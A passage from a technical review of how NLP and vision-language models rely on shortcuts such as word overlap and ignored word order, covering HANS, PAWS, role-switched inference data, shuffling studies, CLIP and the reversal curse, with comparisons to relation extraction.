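GPT-4 did well on lexical overlap, the category that includes exchanged subjects and objects. Mistral scored almost as high, at 96.2, but it also rejected nearly half of the true entailments, so much of that score comes from a general tendency to reject entailment. Llama 2 answered "entailment" almost every time when the prompt contained three random MNLI examples. Three examples are too few to teach a model much about overlap, and they may have just shifted it toward one label.

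Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning raised its score on the constituent pairs without entailment from 80.0 to 94.0 but lowered its score on the subsequence pairs from 73.5 to 61.3. These models are now old, and there seems to be no published HANS score for a 2026 frontier model.

### Who lent the bicycle

Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral (2019), in *Understanding Roles and Entities*, tested swapped roles more directly. They used VerbNet, a lexicon of verbs and their roles, to find 646 verbs that can take the same kind of participant in two roles. They made many of their sentence pairs by filling a template with two names and then swapping the names, as in "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle". The right answer is "neutral", since one loan neither implies nor excludes the other.

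After training on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, BERT scored 20.8% on this test. Adding about 10,000 role-switched examples raised its score to 72.2%. The same addition raised the score of ESIM, an older network, from 54.0% to 87.3%.

These gains are weak evidence that the networks learned to identify roles. In every entailment pair in this dataset, the hypothesis repeats the premise word for word, so a classifier can pass by answering "entailment" only when the two sentences are identical. After the same training, a network called DecAtt reached 75.1%, more than BERT, although McCoy and colleagues describe it as using no information about word order. A classifier can therefore score in that range without identifying who lent the bicycle to whom.

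A second dataset from Mitra and colleagues replaces the names instead, so that "John went to the kitchen" becomes "Peter went to the kitchen". Before training on such pairs, BERT treated two different people as interchangeable and scored 8.4%. Afterwards it scored 80.6%. Classifiers trained on TACRED had almost the opposite problem, because they relied too much on who the entities were. What a network learns about names seems to depend on what helps it predict the labels in its training data.

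### Flights in the wrong direction

In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. A standard dataset, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has 400,000 pairs of questions, but the two questions use exactly the same words in only about 1,000 of them. Four-fifths of those pairs are paraphrases, so the dataset gives a classifier little evidence that rearranging words can change the meaning.

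Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, supplied the missing cases:

1. A program labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation.
2. It rearranges words that have the same label, and a language model picks out natural results. "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York".
3. For sentences from Wikipedia, the researchers also translate text into German and back, which mostly yields true paraphrases with a different word order.
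4. Five people judge each pair, and the researchers keep it if at least four agree.

They trained six networks on QQP, then again on QQP plus 11,988 PAWS pairs. The table shows the accuracy of four of them:

| Network | QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

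About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT initially did little better than a program that always answers "yes". DecAtt's 67.4 is slightly below the score of about 69 that a program would get by always answering "no". BERT and DIIN did learn to use word order, and BERT's QQP score stayed at 90.5. The examples therefore help only networks that can represent word order, but such a network can be small, since DIIN has 590,000 weights and BERT has more than 100 million.

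DIIN's training on the Quora pairs partly carried over to Wikipedia text. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, using the area under the precision-recall curve. DIIN scored 46.0 when trained on QQP alone, 70.5 with the Quora pairs added and 92.9 with Wikipedia pairs added instead.

As with HANS, making a model larger without suitable examples improves its score only modestly. In 2025 experiments by Korakakis and colleagues, BERT large scored 42.9 on PAWS and the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 51.2. Their training method raised the scores to 59.4 and 65.1.

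### Does word order matter to these models at all?

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pre-trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on ordinary text. For comparison, they also trained a version on normal text without any information about word positions.

| Pre-training | MNLI | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
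|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled sentences | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Normal text, no positions | 63.4 | 57.2 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of pre-training comes from learning which words occur together. The PAWS column also suggests that networks can learn to use word order quickly when the training data require it. The version without positions did hardly better than always answering "no" (about 56%), so the task requires word order. The version pre-trained on shuffled text must therefore have learned to use order during fine-tuning, from about 49,000 PAWS pairs.

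*Out of Order* (2020) instead shuffled the words in test sentences. According to Sinha and colleagues, it found that models often gave the same answers to the shuffled sentences across the tasks of GLUE, a widely used set of benchmarks, although judging whether a sentence is grammatical was among the tasks more sensitive to word order.

*UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) shuffles each premise and hypothesis several times. One of its measures is the share of examples for which a model labels at least one shuffled version correctly. This measure makes word order seem to matter less than it does, because it rises with the number of attempts. With ten attempts per example, random guessing among three labels would succeed at least once on 98% of the examples.

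A correct answer to a shuffled sentence isn't necessarily a fault. Given "chopped", "chef" and "onion" in any order, the sensible guess is that the chef chopped the onion. The stronger claim that BERT ignores word order conflicts with the experiment on "the onion chopped the chef", in which BERT's internal vectors still distinguished subject from object.

Those vectors may nevertheless reflect roles only weakly. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with the passive "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles, and with "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, the vector for the original sentence was closer to that of the reversed sentence than to that of the passive, although people judged the passive more similar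 to the original.

In a second experiment with 12 sentence constructions, Denning and colleagues found little information about roles in the models' layer outputs. For BERT, they used the vector of the whole-sentence token, which EM-C also passes to its output layer. They did find role information in some of BERT's attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within each layer. Their BERT had no training on relations, so the comparison with EM-C is indirect, but the findings fit EM-C's poor result in the direction test and its recovery after training on both orders.

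### Captions as bags of words

Models that match images with text make similar mistakes. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words, and what to do about it?* that CLIP and related models often fail to choose correctly between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the usual benchmarks, a model has to pick out an image's caption from those of other images, which rarely requires word order. Training on captions with swapped words improved the results.

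In 2025, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* traced the problem to the comparison between CLIP's text vectors and image vectors. Both kinds of vector contain information about which property belongs to which object, but the comparison makes poor use of it. BERT's information about roles likewise has too little influence on its answers.

### The reversal curse is a problem of memory

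The reversal curse concerns facts that a model has to recall, though it sounds like the direction problem in relation extraction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. The model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description. For facts trained with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time when the question followed the training order and 0.0% when the question reversed it.

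Real facts show a similar asymmetry. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but it named the celebrity in only 33% when given the parent. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and GPT-4 may also have declined to answer some questions about private people.

Berglund and colleagues point out that the reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt, where GPT-4 can infer "B is A" from "A is B" without difficulty. In relation classification the sentence is always in the input, so the reversal curse can't explain why a model gets the direction of a relation wrong unless the model ignores the sentence and relies on memory. The reversal curse is more relevant to the test of large language models with dictionary definitions, where the model has to supply the relation itself.

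The remedies differ too. Training on exchanged markers taught BERT to handle both directions in new sentences, but when Berglund and colleagues included other facts in both orders in the training data, GPT-3 still couldn't reverse the facts it had seen in only one order.

### Backgrounds in pictures and wording in sentences

Image classifiers provide some of the best-known examples of shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues cite a network that recognised monkeys well but could label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures appeared with people. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on pictures with different combinations of objects, backgrounds and watermarks, then tested them with mismatched backgrounds and watermarks. The classifier trained on objects alone did well overall. Training with backgrounds hurt performance the most, and training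 with watermarks hurt it much less.

The guitar and the background lie outside the object, and the monkey would still be a monkey without them. Texture is a less clear case because it belongs to the object, but a classifier that relies on texture instead of shape still uses something that could change without changing the right answer. The wording of a sentence is different, because without "was born" the sentence about Edward no longer states a date of birth. One can therefore train an image classifier on random backgrounds, but removing the verb from a sentence would remove the evidence along with the shortcut. The training examples have to keep the wording and vary the pair of entities instead.

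### What relation extraction shares and what it doesn't

In all the text tasks, BERT did well on the usual test, failed when a cue no longer went with the right answer, and improved after training on examples of that kind. The sizes of BERT and the measures differ, so the rows below are only roughly comparable:

| Test for BERT | Before | After targeted training | Usual benchmark afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
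| HANS, lexical overlap without entailment (accuracy) | 16 | 100 | 84.4 |
| Role-switched sentences (accuracy) | 20.8 | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| PAWS, Quora pairs (accuracy) | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| SemEval with exchanged markers, EM-C large (macro-F1) | 16.0 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| CRE, false pairs rejected | 63.7 | 72.7 | 69.9 |

BERT started much higher on CRE than on the other tests and improved much less. CRE's sentences come from an encyclopedia and vary a great deal, whereas most of the other tests came from templates or mechanical changes. Where new training examples brought scores close to perfect, the gains may partly reflect how closely those examples resembled the test.

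Relation extraction also differs in the kind of error the classifier makes. If BERT labels "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer called the judge", it attributes to the sentence something the sentence doesn't state. A classifier that labels John and 1561 as "date of birth" may have correctly identified that Edward was born in 1561, but the task was to label the relation between John and 1561.

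Models can ignore part of the input in other tasks too. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers given only the hypothesis can do far better than chance on natural language inference datasets. But in relation extraction, the ignored part can be just the few markers that identify the entities, and the same sentence can come with many different questions. A model therefore has to both understand the sentence and attend to the marked pair. GPT-4 scored 96.7% on HANS's overlap pairs with entailment and 100% on those without. This suggests that it could usually tell who did what to whom in short sentences, but not that it would keep to the marked pair in a sentence with several people and several relations.
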